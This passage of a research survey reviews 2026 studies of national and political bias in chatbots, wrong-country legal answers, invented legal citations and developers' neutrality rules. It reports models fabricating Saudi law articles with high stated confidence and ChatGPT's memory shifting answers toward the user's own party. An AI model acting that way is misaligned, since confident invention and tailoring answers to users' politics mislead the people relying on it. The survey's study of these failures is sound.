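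A preference for American accounts doesn't necessarily show bias, because the American account may be more accurate in some disputes. The researchers also drafted some of the accounts with other language models before revising them, so one side's account may be better written.

Adding a request for an unbiased answer, free from stereotypes, made little difference. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account in 83% of answers instead of 81%, and GigaChat in 67% instead of 71%. Each model gave only 42 answers, three for each of 14 events, so these are changes of one and two answers. Llama moved the most, choosing "both right" in 52% of answers instead of 43%. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a much larger effect, raising the share of answers that chose the Chinese account to between 93% and 100%. A role gives the model a definite instruction to follow, while a request to be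 unbiased doesn't identify which of its judgments is biased.

Naming the country behind each account affected some models more than others. GigaChat's preference for the American account fell from 71% to 14%, and it called both accounts right 62% of the time. GPT-4o-mini still chose the American account in 71% of answers. Seeing the names may make some models answer more diplomatically, so a test that names the countries could miss part of their slant.

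### The same war crime, with the countries swapped

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events because real cases differ in their merits. In one scenario, the Russian air force drops a large bomb on an apartment building and kills 106 Ukrainian civilians. A scenario paired with it swaps the two countries. Seven open-weight models were asked to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side. An LLM judge then scored how differently each model treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15.

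Scores for countries in conflict or tension ranged from 2.9 to 5.0. Most of that is noise, because the answers still differed by 2.5 points when the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the prompt's first line, compared with 3.8 points when they swapped the countries. Better evidence of bias is that every model treated rivals such as Russia and Ukraine less evenly than it treated invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The difference was smallest for Google's Gemma 4 (0.5 points) and largest for one of Alibaba's two Qwen 3.5 models (2.1 points).

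What models know about countries explains part of the difference in how they judge them. When a scenario about a Saudi air strike was changed to make Yemen the attacker, a Qwen model objected that Yemen's forces have no such bombs. The objection is reasonable, but it means only Yemen gets the benefit of the doubt.

Where the answers favoured a side, pooled over all seven models, they favoured Ukraine over Russia in 176 pairs and Russia over Ukraine in 28. South Korea beat North Korea by 192 to 23, Israel beat Iran by 171 to 22, and the United States beat China by 154 to 48, although three of the seven models are Chinese. The judge may itself be biased. When the researchers hid the countries' names from it in a smaller sample, the American share against China fell from 79% to 54%, while Ukraine's share against Russia fell only from 82% to 72%. One invented country, Aurelia, also beat another,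 Ferrum, by 28 to 9, so a lopsided count can arise without political bias.

Abboud and colleagues also had the user claim to be a law student from one of the two countries. This changed the answers a good deal, but seldom in favour of the student's country. On a scale from −1 (every answer moved away from the user's country) to 1 (every answer moved toward it), the models scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Only the highest score, from the larger Qwen model, was statistically significant.

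### What chatbots write when nobody demands a verdict

All these tests make a model choose, rate or argue. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026), Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues instead asked the free versions of eight chatbots for short descriptions. Their neutral questions covered 30 topics in 15 countries, including Mexico's judicial reform and corruption in Colombia and Spain. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 5.

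The answers were mostly sober. Average scores for neutrality ranged from 3.75 for Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 for the United Kingdom. The experts found that the answers lacked details, many of them unflattering. Chatbots described Romania's hospitals as short of money and staff but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate the news there. Several described Egypt's elections as tightly controlled, but some were clearer than others about the methods, such as disqualifying candidates and jailing challengers. In answers about West Papua, they tended to refer to "long-standing tensions".

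These answers are too mild, the opposite of the press-freedom result. They are also evidence against the idea that heavy domestic criticism makes a model harsh, since the Romanian press covered those scandals at length. A chatbot that would pick "not very" on a questionnaire may write "faces challenges" in a paragraph. A tester applying Country X's law could therefore find the same model too harsh or too mild, depending on the form of the question.

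Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots better serve countries that have more English-language and institutional material about them. Their scores support this only loosely. Egypt and Brazil tied for the highest factual accuracy, at 4.38, and France was among the lowest for balance.

### Which way does national bias run?

On international disputes, most of the evidence suggests that models favor the United States and its partners, even some models developed elsewhere. GigaChat preferred American accounts of the Cold War, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan above China, and models from three continents judged Ukraine less harshly than Russia. English training text is the most obvious possible cause, since all these results come from questions asked in English.

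Besides this tilt, some models show a smaller bias in favour of their home country. This is clearest when Chinese models judge China. American models rated the American press generously, but so did Qwen, a Chinese model, so the reputation of the United States may explain some of that. There is almost no evidence of home bias for France.

Results for Qwen models depend heavily on the test. In Bladon and Bent's invented border incidents, a small chat version of Qwen 2.5 favoured China by 18 to 1 in English. The much larger version that Salnikov and colleagues tested chose the American account of real events somewhat more often than the Chinese one. With an invented incident, a model can use only the countries' names, while with a real one it can also draw on what its training data said about the event. A claim like "Country X's law is weak" could resemble either case, depending on how much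 the training data covered that law.

Studies do not agree on how models judge governments in general. GPT-4o rates countries as less democratic than V-Dem does, while Llama rates them as more democratic. The models' largest errors about press freedom concern the freest countries, while their largest errors about democracy concern countries that are mostly poor and less free. The two studies used different questions, scales and experts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o is the only model family they both tested. Giving both questionnaires to the same models would show whether the results differ because of the models or because of how the studies measured them.

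## When is a wrong claim about a country's law a gap in knowledge?

A model can wrongly describe Country X's law as weak without being biased against Country X. It may have learned too little about the law, or it may be describing another country's law.

A model may state a real rule from the wrong jurisdiction. It may also have the right country but get the law wrong, because it invents a provision, misdescribes a real one or uses a version that doesn't govern the case. Either mistake can lead to a bad evaluation, such as "the law is weak", which may follow sensibly from the model's false account of the law.

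Suppose Country X's Labour Act allows dismissal only for reasons listed in the act, requires a month's notice, and gives workers 60 days to complain to a tribunal. A worker there asks a chatbot in English whether an employer can fire someone without a reason, and doesn't mention the country. The chatbot answers that employment is generally "at will", so the employer can end it at any time without notice or explanation, and concludes that workers have little protection. That is roughly right for the United States, where nearly every state follows the at-will rule. Because the answer doesn't mention the United States, the worker takes it as a description of Country X's law and may miss the 60-day deadline.

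A correctly scoped answer would begin by asking where the person works. If the person named Country X and the model had the act available, it would explain that the employer needs one of the listed reasons and must give notice, and that the worker can go to the tribunal. That answer would no longer support the conclusion that "workers have little protection." The conclusion could still be true in practice, for instance if the tribunal takes three years to hear a case, but it would need its own evidence.

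The same mistake can also make a country's law look better than it is. If the model assumes that a worker in an at-will state works somewhere with strict dismissal rules, it will describe rights the worker doesn't have.

### Which country do models assume?

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance and protection from dismissal, without naming a country. They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models in English and in Chinese. They ran each prompt three times, with no system prompt, with one requesting a helpful and concise answer, and with one requiring a single answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they described. A second annotator labelled a sample and agreed with the first on 83% of it.

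The table pools the seven models and leaves out the "helpful" condition, which gave broadly similar results to having no system prompt.

| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single country | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no system prompt | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, single answer demanded | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
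| Chinese, no system prompt | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Chinese, single answer demanded | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

In English, most answers weren't specific to one country until the instructions required it, and then three quarters used American rules. In Chinese, about half used China's rules even without that instruction. All seven models' answers shifted in the same direction with the language, so a Chinese speaker working in Germany could get Chinese labour law from an American chatbot.

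These percentages are not error rates, because an answer about American law is correct for a user in Ohio. Wang and Suresh did not measure how often real users receive the wrong country's rules, but they cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules.

When a question in English doesn't name a country, assuming the United States is at least a reasonable guess. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same assumption in other languages. They translated 44 questions, such as the legal drinking age and the number of paid vacation days, into 12 languages, and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. They then asked 32 models the questions without naming a place, and used an LLM judge to check which countries' answers appeared in the responses.

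Some countries happen to share the American answer, so the researchers subtracted the matches they would expect by coincidence:

US default = share of responses containing the US answer − share expected by coincidence

For questions in languages other than English, this was 24 percentage points (50% − 26%). In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unasked. In another 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. In a further 8.7%, it picked the option that matched the United States when several countries shared the language. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number might answer 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number.

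Only the 6.5% are clear cases of a model giving the wrong country's law. An extra fact about the United States does little harm by itself, but it can become the standard for judging another country's law. If Country X requires ten days of paid leave, its law looks generous compared with the United States, which requires none, but stingy compared with the European Union, which requires four weeks.

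The US default was 30 points for questions about state and country but only 5 for questions about law. The lower figure offers limited reassurance because the law group has just three questions, on jaywalking, pepper spray and paid vacation. The researchers filed questions about the drinking age, parental leave and compulsory schooling under state and country, although these are legal rules too.

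Post-training seems to strengthen the default. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the tuned versions listed more possible answers per question, with the United States often among the additions.

Models still sometimes gave the American answer when the question named another country. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models don't default to the American answer only because they lack knowledge. But a more accurate model can still give fewer wrong American answers in total, because it makes fewer errors. For example, a model that is wrong 30% of the time, with a tenth of its errors American, makes three such errors per 100 answers, while one that is wrong 10% of the time, with a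 fifth of its errors American, makes two.

### Knowing the law but applying the wrong one

Models can apply the wrong law even when they answer correctly about a single jurisdiction. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests them with questions that apply Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts, such as a 16-year-old buying a paid online membership. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. When the models had to match several conclusions to the three jurisdictions, GPT-5.6 got all three right only 43.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 40.5%, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

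The near-perfect scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions that three other models had answered consistently. The low scores may also exaggerate the confusion. GPT-5.6 usually got either all three matches right or none, so the task's format may have caused some of the failures.

A similar problem occurs with old and new versions of a law. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier laws in 2021, but the earlier ones still govern many disputes about older events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of real Chinese cases and scored how well they picked the provisions the court had cited, in the right version. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old laws. Yet when shown a provision and asked which law it came from, the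 models were right 88% to 100% of the time.

Reminding the models to consider when the events happened, without hinting at the answer, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only to about 0.1. So some of these errors come from a default that a prompt can correct, and more legal knowledge would not necessarily fix them.

### Where models know less

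In other cases the knowledge is missing, more often for some places than others. Measuring this is difficult because legal systems divide their rules differently, so a test of one statute from each country might compare a broad code with a narrow act.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, avoided this problem by using functionalism, a comparative law approach that starts with a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. They took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit and removed details that revealed the location. In one, a landlord still hasn't returned a tenant's deposit 45 days after the lease ended. They asked three models from late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model answered ten times, and two lawyers checked its most frequent answer by looking up the cited provision and comparing it with the model's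 summary.

| City | Any error in the law cited or its summary | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The paper calls all of these hallucinations, even minor ones such as citing a neighbouring subsection. Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that did not exist. More often, the model cited a real law but got its contents wrong.

On employment, the subject of the dismissal example, the error rate was 41% for Sydney, 43% for Los Angeles and 48% for London. Sydney's error rate was highest on housing, at 79%, compared with 55% for Los Angeles. Australia's main employment act is national, while tenancy law differs by state, and every answer that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained an error. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because fewer web pages discuss their laws. They did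 not test this, and the London questions may have been harder, since the relevant rules are spread over more statutes.

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's law and about 7% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's. The sample was small because usage limits cut the planned 720 answers to 372.

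The language of the question made no consistent difference here, although it strongly affects models' opinions of governments. In 15 answers about rights that have a well-known article in the European law but none in the Saudi one, the models made up answers within the Saudi law's own numbering and never gave the European article number.

A law can look weaker than it is when some of its requirements are in separate regulations, as in some of Alrajeh's questions. The Saudi law, for example, leaves the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to regulations. A model with information about only the law itself might answer that companies have no deadline. In six of nine answers to questions about such deadlines, the tested models instead wrongly attributed the deadline to an article of the law.

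### Separating ignorance from slant

If gaps in a model's knowledge repeatedly make the same countries' laws look bad, its answers are still slanted. But the remedy depends on the cause, because giving the model the correct law should change a judgment that comes from ignorance and may not change one that comes from an opinion about the country.

Imagine a tester who asks a model 100 times at each step how well the law protects workers from dismissal:

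| What the prompt contains | Answers of "little protection" |
|---|---|
| No country | 60 |
| Country X's name | 45 |
| Country X's name and the text of its act | 25 |
| Country Y's name and the same text | 10 |

Naming the country removes 15 of the negative answers, which the model gave because it assumed another place. Supplying the act removes 20 more, which came from missing or false knowledge. The remaining difference of 15 between Country X and Country Y is slant, because only the name has changed. The last 10 negative answers could reflect a fair reading of the act or a harsh standard that the model applies to every country.

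The questions must be about the text of the act, since the two countries may enforce it differently.

A wrong claim can also come from both ignorance and slant. If a model's training data contains nothing about Country X's labour law but many complaints about its government, the model may fill the gap with a stereotype. Giving the model the text of the law could then correct this answer, but the stereotype could still affect the next one.

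### Which remedies work for a knowledge gap?

To avoid answers based on the wrong jurisdiction, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask for the location or, if it answers first, state at the start which country it is assuming. They tested neither measure, and they acknowledge that constant questions would annoy users. In the dismissal example, though, one question would have been enough.

If the model doesn't know the law, software can retrieve the statute and put it in the prompt. How well this works depends heavily on the search. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. STARA, a specialised tool from academic researchers, got 83% right. The commercial tools Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI got 64% and 58%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that government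 lawyers had listed, so it would report most of them as absent. A user could easily conclude that a state's law is weak.

Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions missing from the lawyers' list, and correcting the list raised STARA's measured accuracy to 92%. Some of STARA's remaining errors came from rules that had expired but were still printed in the code, and others from rules that appear only in regulations, which it did not search. Retrieval therefore has to cover regulations and dates as well as statutes. The model must also connect each text with the right country, which may be why retrieval helped only a little in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

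When the law can't be found, the model should say that it is unsure. Its stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should do so. In Alrajeh's test, 91% of the invented citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. Asking the same question repeatedly works better. Curran and colleagues found that the more of a model's ten answers were identical, the less likely the answer was to contain an error. But this check would miss an error the model makes every time, such as always assuming that American law applies.

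None of these remedies removes an opinion. A model with the right country and the full text of the Labour Act can still write that a month's notice is too short, because the act doesn't establish how long notice should be. Adding uncertainty only changes "the law is weak" to "the law may be weak". Asking ten times can make an opinion look reliable, because a model with a firm slant will repeat it each time.

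Even-handedness training targets opinions, so it can leave factual errors uncorrected. A model that has learned never to call a country's law weak could still wrongly answer that an employer in Country X needs no reason to fire someone.

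## Which way do models lean in party politics?

Audits published in 2026 mostly place language models left of centre in party politics, but their results differ on how far. OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in an American test and the most balanced ones in a Swedish test a few months later.

### Thirty-word answers to American questions

The Washington Post ran the American test, which Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The newspaper asked six models more than two dozen political questions, taken from an earlier study of how slanted Americans find chatbots' answers, and limited every answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results for each model.

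| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave answers in favor of single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. Only one of its answers was purely right-leaning. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, also leaned left.

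Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context. The word limit probably did make the answers more one-sided, but balanced answers were still possible, since Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into 30 words. Chance is not a good explanation for the one-sided answers, because the newspaper asked every question five times and the results stayed fairly stable. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The newspaper used the companies' programming interfaces with its own system prompt, so the consumer chatbots may behave differently.

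The scoring also treats a one-sided answer as slanted even when the other side has a weak case. Only Gemini offered an argument for the United States conquering territory for its resources, and few readers would call the other five models biased for leaving that out. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Such conflicts can't explain the answers on tax rates or the electoral college, where the dispute is largely about values.

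### The Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's September election. They gave each model 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a social media post, on each of 107 policy proposals, rather than asking for its opinions. Each task came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, so each model received 24,717 prompts (148,302 in total). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text on a five-step scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, or marked it as a refusal. The researchers have not yet finished checking these labels against human ones.

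With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and on 50 it wrote mostly one-sided texts in support of the proposal.

Most of the proposals came from Swedish voting-advice websites, which also record where the eight parliamentary parties stand. The researchers could therefore compute how far each model was from each party:

distance = average over 97 proposals of |model's position − party's position|

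Positions run from −2 (against) to +2 (for). The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, as to the Social Democrats. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

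This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. The websites give parties only the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party has the mildest positions. All 48 distances in the study are between 1.45 and 1.92. A model with moderate left-wing views and a model with no views could therefore get similar results.

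The "neutral" prompts were not quite neutral either. One example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a text in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, even though some of the proposals contradict each other. Excluding Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which in Sweden are demands from opposite sides.

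Comparing the models with each other largely avoids this problem, because they all received the same prompts. Grok stands out. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and supported repealing the act much more strongly than the others did (+1.92). It also favoured making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five were neutral on average (−0.03), and it showed more support for deportations and life sentences for teenagers. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to reflect his politics. Grok's one-sided answer on trans rights in the American test fits that account, though neither test can show what xAI did to the model.

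Users could easily override these tendencies. The models complied with 97% to 99% of requests for a text against a proposal and 83% to 93% of requests for one in favour.

### Left of whom?

Whether a model leans left or right depends on which country's parties it is compared with. Suppose a model recommends that employers give two months' notice before dismissing someone. That is to the left of every party in a country where the parties propose between two weeks and one month, but it matches the party furthest to the right in a country where they propose between two and four months.

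The American and Swedish tests ask about different policies. Endorsing single-payer health care counts as left-leaning in the United States, where the parties disagree about how much the government should pay for treatment. The Swedish list asks whether the central government should take over health care. American tests also ask about the death penalty, which most Americans support, while the Swedish list asks about prison for children. A US centrist who wants lower taxes and private health insurance could be well to the right in Sweden.

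Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study of the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest the results differ because Sweden is generally further left. Party labels are also hard to compare between countries. The Swedish Social Democrats are slightly left of centre on the economy but have moved right on crime and defence, so a model close to them may not be left-wing on every issue.

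### Voting in three parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the motions' introductions, which often argue for the proposal, and told the models to answer only "for" or "against", though they could also abstain on the Spanish motions. The eight models that voted in all three countries were mostly small and are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B.

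Political scientists had rated the parties on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a cultural one from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers worked out how to predict a party's ratings from its votes, then applied the same method to the models' votes.

The models scored centre-left overall, but their position varied by country. In the Netherlands they were near the progressive parties on the economy. On culture, however, they scored 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. In Norway they were much closer to the progressive parties. In Spain they were slightly further right on the economy and nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties.

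A simple count of matching votes gives a clearer left-wing result. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. Part of this could come from a tendency to answer "for", since a model that approves nearly every motion will agree most with parties that do the same.

A second experiment gets around that problem. The researchers told the model that a particular party had proposed the motion, changed only the party's name, and measured

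party effect = (motions supported with the party named − motions supported with no party named) / all motions

If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 45 when they are attributed to Vox, the far-right Spanish party, the effect of naming the party is −15 percentage points. Most models supported motions less when they were attributed to a conservative or far-right party, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o-mini in all three countries. The exceptions included Mistral 7B, which supported motions less when they were attributed to almost any Norwegian party, and Llama 2, which generally supported motions more when a party was named.

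Because the text of the motion stays the same, this is good evidence that the party's name affects the vote. The effect may not all be prejudice, since a brief motion to "review" asylum rules probably means something different coming from Vox than from the Socialists, and a careful human reader would take that into account.

### Which party should I vote for?

Researchers affiliated with Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society ran two tests in February and March 2026 on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The models' answers to a questionnaire for parliamentary candidates placed them all at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

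The researchers also created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to the questionnaire and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as their first choice. A left-wing lean doesn't fully explain this pattern, because Liberal Alliance is on the right, as are the three neglected parties. The chatbots may also favour parties with a distinctive profile, which are easier to match with a voter.

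Before Spain's November 2026 general election, researchers from the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights asked six assistants 61 questions in each of four languages, such as which party handles immigration best. Only 10.2% of the 1,464 answers recommended a party, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Grok recommended one 40.6% of the time, and Claude and Gemini less than 1%. ChatGPT's rate had fallen from more than 43% in January to 14.3%, so such results can go out of date quickly.

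The Socialists received 23.6% of the recommendations, the left-wing Sumar 16.1%, the conservative People's Party 15.7% and Vox 10.4%. About two thirds of the answers that named a party came from Grok, so these shares are weak evidence about the other assistants. ChatGPT named the Socialists far more often than any other party, while Grok named them about as often as the People's Party.

ChatGPT's 14% is not directly comparable to the much lower rate that the Algorithms+Elections Project found in the United States, where 2 of 576 answers were outright recommendations. The Spanish researchers mostly asked which party is best on an issue, and a chatbot can answer that without telling anyone how to vote.

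### Longer conversations and Grok's uncertain score

A single question may not reveal a lean that appears under pressure. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 role-played stories, each with four stages. In one story, a city installs AI cameras, a privacy group asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and the police then wrongly flag the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model described its character's thoughts and decided what to do. Three LLM judges rated the answers on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and a weighted sum of the ratings gave a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

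Seven of the eight models scored on the left. Grok scored on the right, which is negative on this scale, but Khetan and Khetan give three different figures for it: −22.7 in the text, −7.81 in a table of averages and −17.84 in a table of trait scores. They don't show how they calculated the first, and by their own test the second is not significantly different from zero. The third follows from the ten trait scores and their weights. Grok is the most right-leaning of the eight on any of these figures, but how far it leans is unclear.

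The zero point is a bigger problem, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of +15.5. The seven other models average about 30 in one table and 22 in the other, so their lean is only about 15 or 7 points when measured from the balanced answer.

The choice of traits probably contributes to this. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, so a cautious answer moves a model's score to the left whatever its politics. In the table of trait scores, Claude is 45 points to the left of Grok, and these two traits account for about 14 of those points.

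The stories made the models take firmer positions without changing their politics much. Commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 for direct questions to 4.5 in the stories, while the average political score moved by only 0.6 points between the first stage and the last. Not all the positions were left-wing. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage, and no model supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Some of these results may reflect the characters the models were playing.

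### When the chatbot remembers the user

These tests all used models with no memory of the person asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project instead used volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts in five states with competitive Senate races. Its preliminary results show that memory moved the answers slightly toward the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The added slant was greatest for questions about the news, while the sources and tone hardly changed. The only two outright voting recommendations came with memory on.

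When a model shifts its answers equally in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, the two groups read slightly different accounts of the same election. An ordinary audit would miss this slant because the shifts cancel out in the average.

A shift toward the user's side can make an answer less one-sided. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for, the answer was rated −1.5 (favouring the Democrats) with memory off and 0 with memory on. If ChatGPT's usual answer leans left, personalisation could move its answers to Republicans closer to the middle and its answers to Democrats further left.

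The experiment may underestimate the effect of personalisation, because a chatbot can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Still, the average effect was too small to explain a result like GPT-5.5's 80%.

### Is the left lean real?

The best evidence that the lean is real is that very different methods find it. Most models come out at the centre or to the left of it on American policy questions, Danish candidate questionnaires and votes in three parliaments. The lean also appears in models whose developers wanted the opposite, such as Arya and, in the American test, Grok, which gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. This suggests a source the developers share, such as the left-leaning text in training data. Most chatbots also don't seem to shift towards whoever is in power. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*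 describes a test of seven chatbots on political quizzes, in which only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

However, the same models give different results on different topics and tasks. The American and Swedish tests used the same version of Grok. It leaned somewhat left overall in the American test, but in the Swedish one it was well to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender. OpenAI's models were mostly one-sided in the American test and mostly balanced in the Swedish one, though the versions may have differed and the Swedish tasks allowed much longer answers.

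If a model's lean varies by topic, its overall score depends on which questions the testers choose. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on 80% of economic questions and 30% of questions about crime. On a test with 20 economic questions and 10 about crime, it gives 19 left-wing answers out of 30, or 63%. On a test with 10 economic questions and 20 about crime, it gives 14, or 47%, and seems to lean slightly right.

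There is therefore strong evidence that models lean left on many American policy questions, at least in short answers, but weaker evidence that they favour a particular party. A model whose answers support higher taxes will agree with left-wing parties about taxes even if it treats every party alike. Of these tests, only the experiment with swapped party names separates agreement with a party's policies from bias for or against the party itself. It found a bias against right-wing parties, but mostly in models that few people still use.

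## How do alignment training and guardrails curb opinionated claims?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't want their models to lean politically, whatever the audits find. Each company publishes a long document of norms for its models, and trains and instructs them to follow it, with mixed success.

### What developers ask for

In its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) says a model should answer factual questions according to the best evidence. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context such as laws and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for what it calls fundamental human rights violations, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should answer that it is wrong. On controversial topics, the model should also avoid subjective terms unless it quotes someone or cites a specific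 source. For example, the bare statement "Country X's law is weak" breaks this rule because "weak" is subjective, but the same words could be acceptable as a quotation.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. A jirga is a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law. OpenAI rejects an answer that adds that modern courts should probably replace jirgas, calling it judgmental. The approved answer explains that people value the councils where formal courts are hard to reach, and that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or international human rights standards. It doesn't name any critics or rulings, so the reader has little to check.

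OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the Spec, in August 2026, that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for a question like "Why is Country X's law so weak?", which assumes that the law is weak.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also stay accurate and thorough on sensitive subjects. The request to avoid unsolicited opinions doesn't clearly cover a user who asks whether Country X's law is weak, because that user has solicited one. OpenAI's default is stricter. When a user asks whether the model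 believes in affirmative action, one approved answer is that it has no opinion but can explain the different views.

Both companies let businesses that build on their models change these defaults, within limits. A model that gives balanced answers in its maker's own app may therefore give one-sided answers in another business's product.

Neither document is neutral about governments. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, and it judges legitimacy partly by whether elections, courts and a free press can hold the powerful to account. A model that learns this standard learns a view of what makes a legal system good. Many people share that view, but a government that rejects independent courts would call it biased. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions."

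An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI uses the term in its exception to the rule against taking sides. The two companies may therefore give their models different standards for judging, say, a law that bans a religion.

The behaviour of Google's and xAI's models offers some hints about the companies' policies. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers in the Washington Post's test, which is consistent with a norm of balance. xAI seems to have designed Grok with a distinctive editorial voice, as *The Neutral Mask* notes. But behaviour is poor evidence of a company's policy, since a model can lean in ways that nobody intended.

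### How a norm becomes behaviour

A published rule affects a model's answers only if the developer trains the model to follow it, instructs the model to follow it, or blocks answers that break it.

The most direct method is fine-tuning on example answers written in the approved style. This teaches form well, such as opening with a definition and then giving the arguments on each side. But no set of examples covers every law in every country, so the model has to extend the pattern to new cases. If nearly all the examples concern American disputes, it may learn to balance its answers on gun control and still call Country X's law weak.

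Preference training works on answers the model already gives. Common methods reward the kind that raters prefer but penalise the model for moving far from where it started, and in the ideal case the result is

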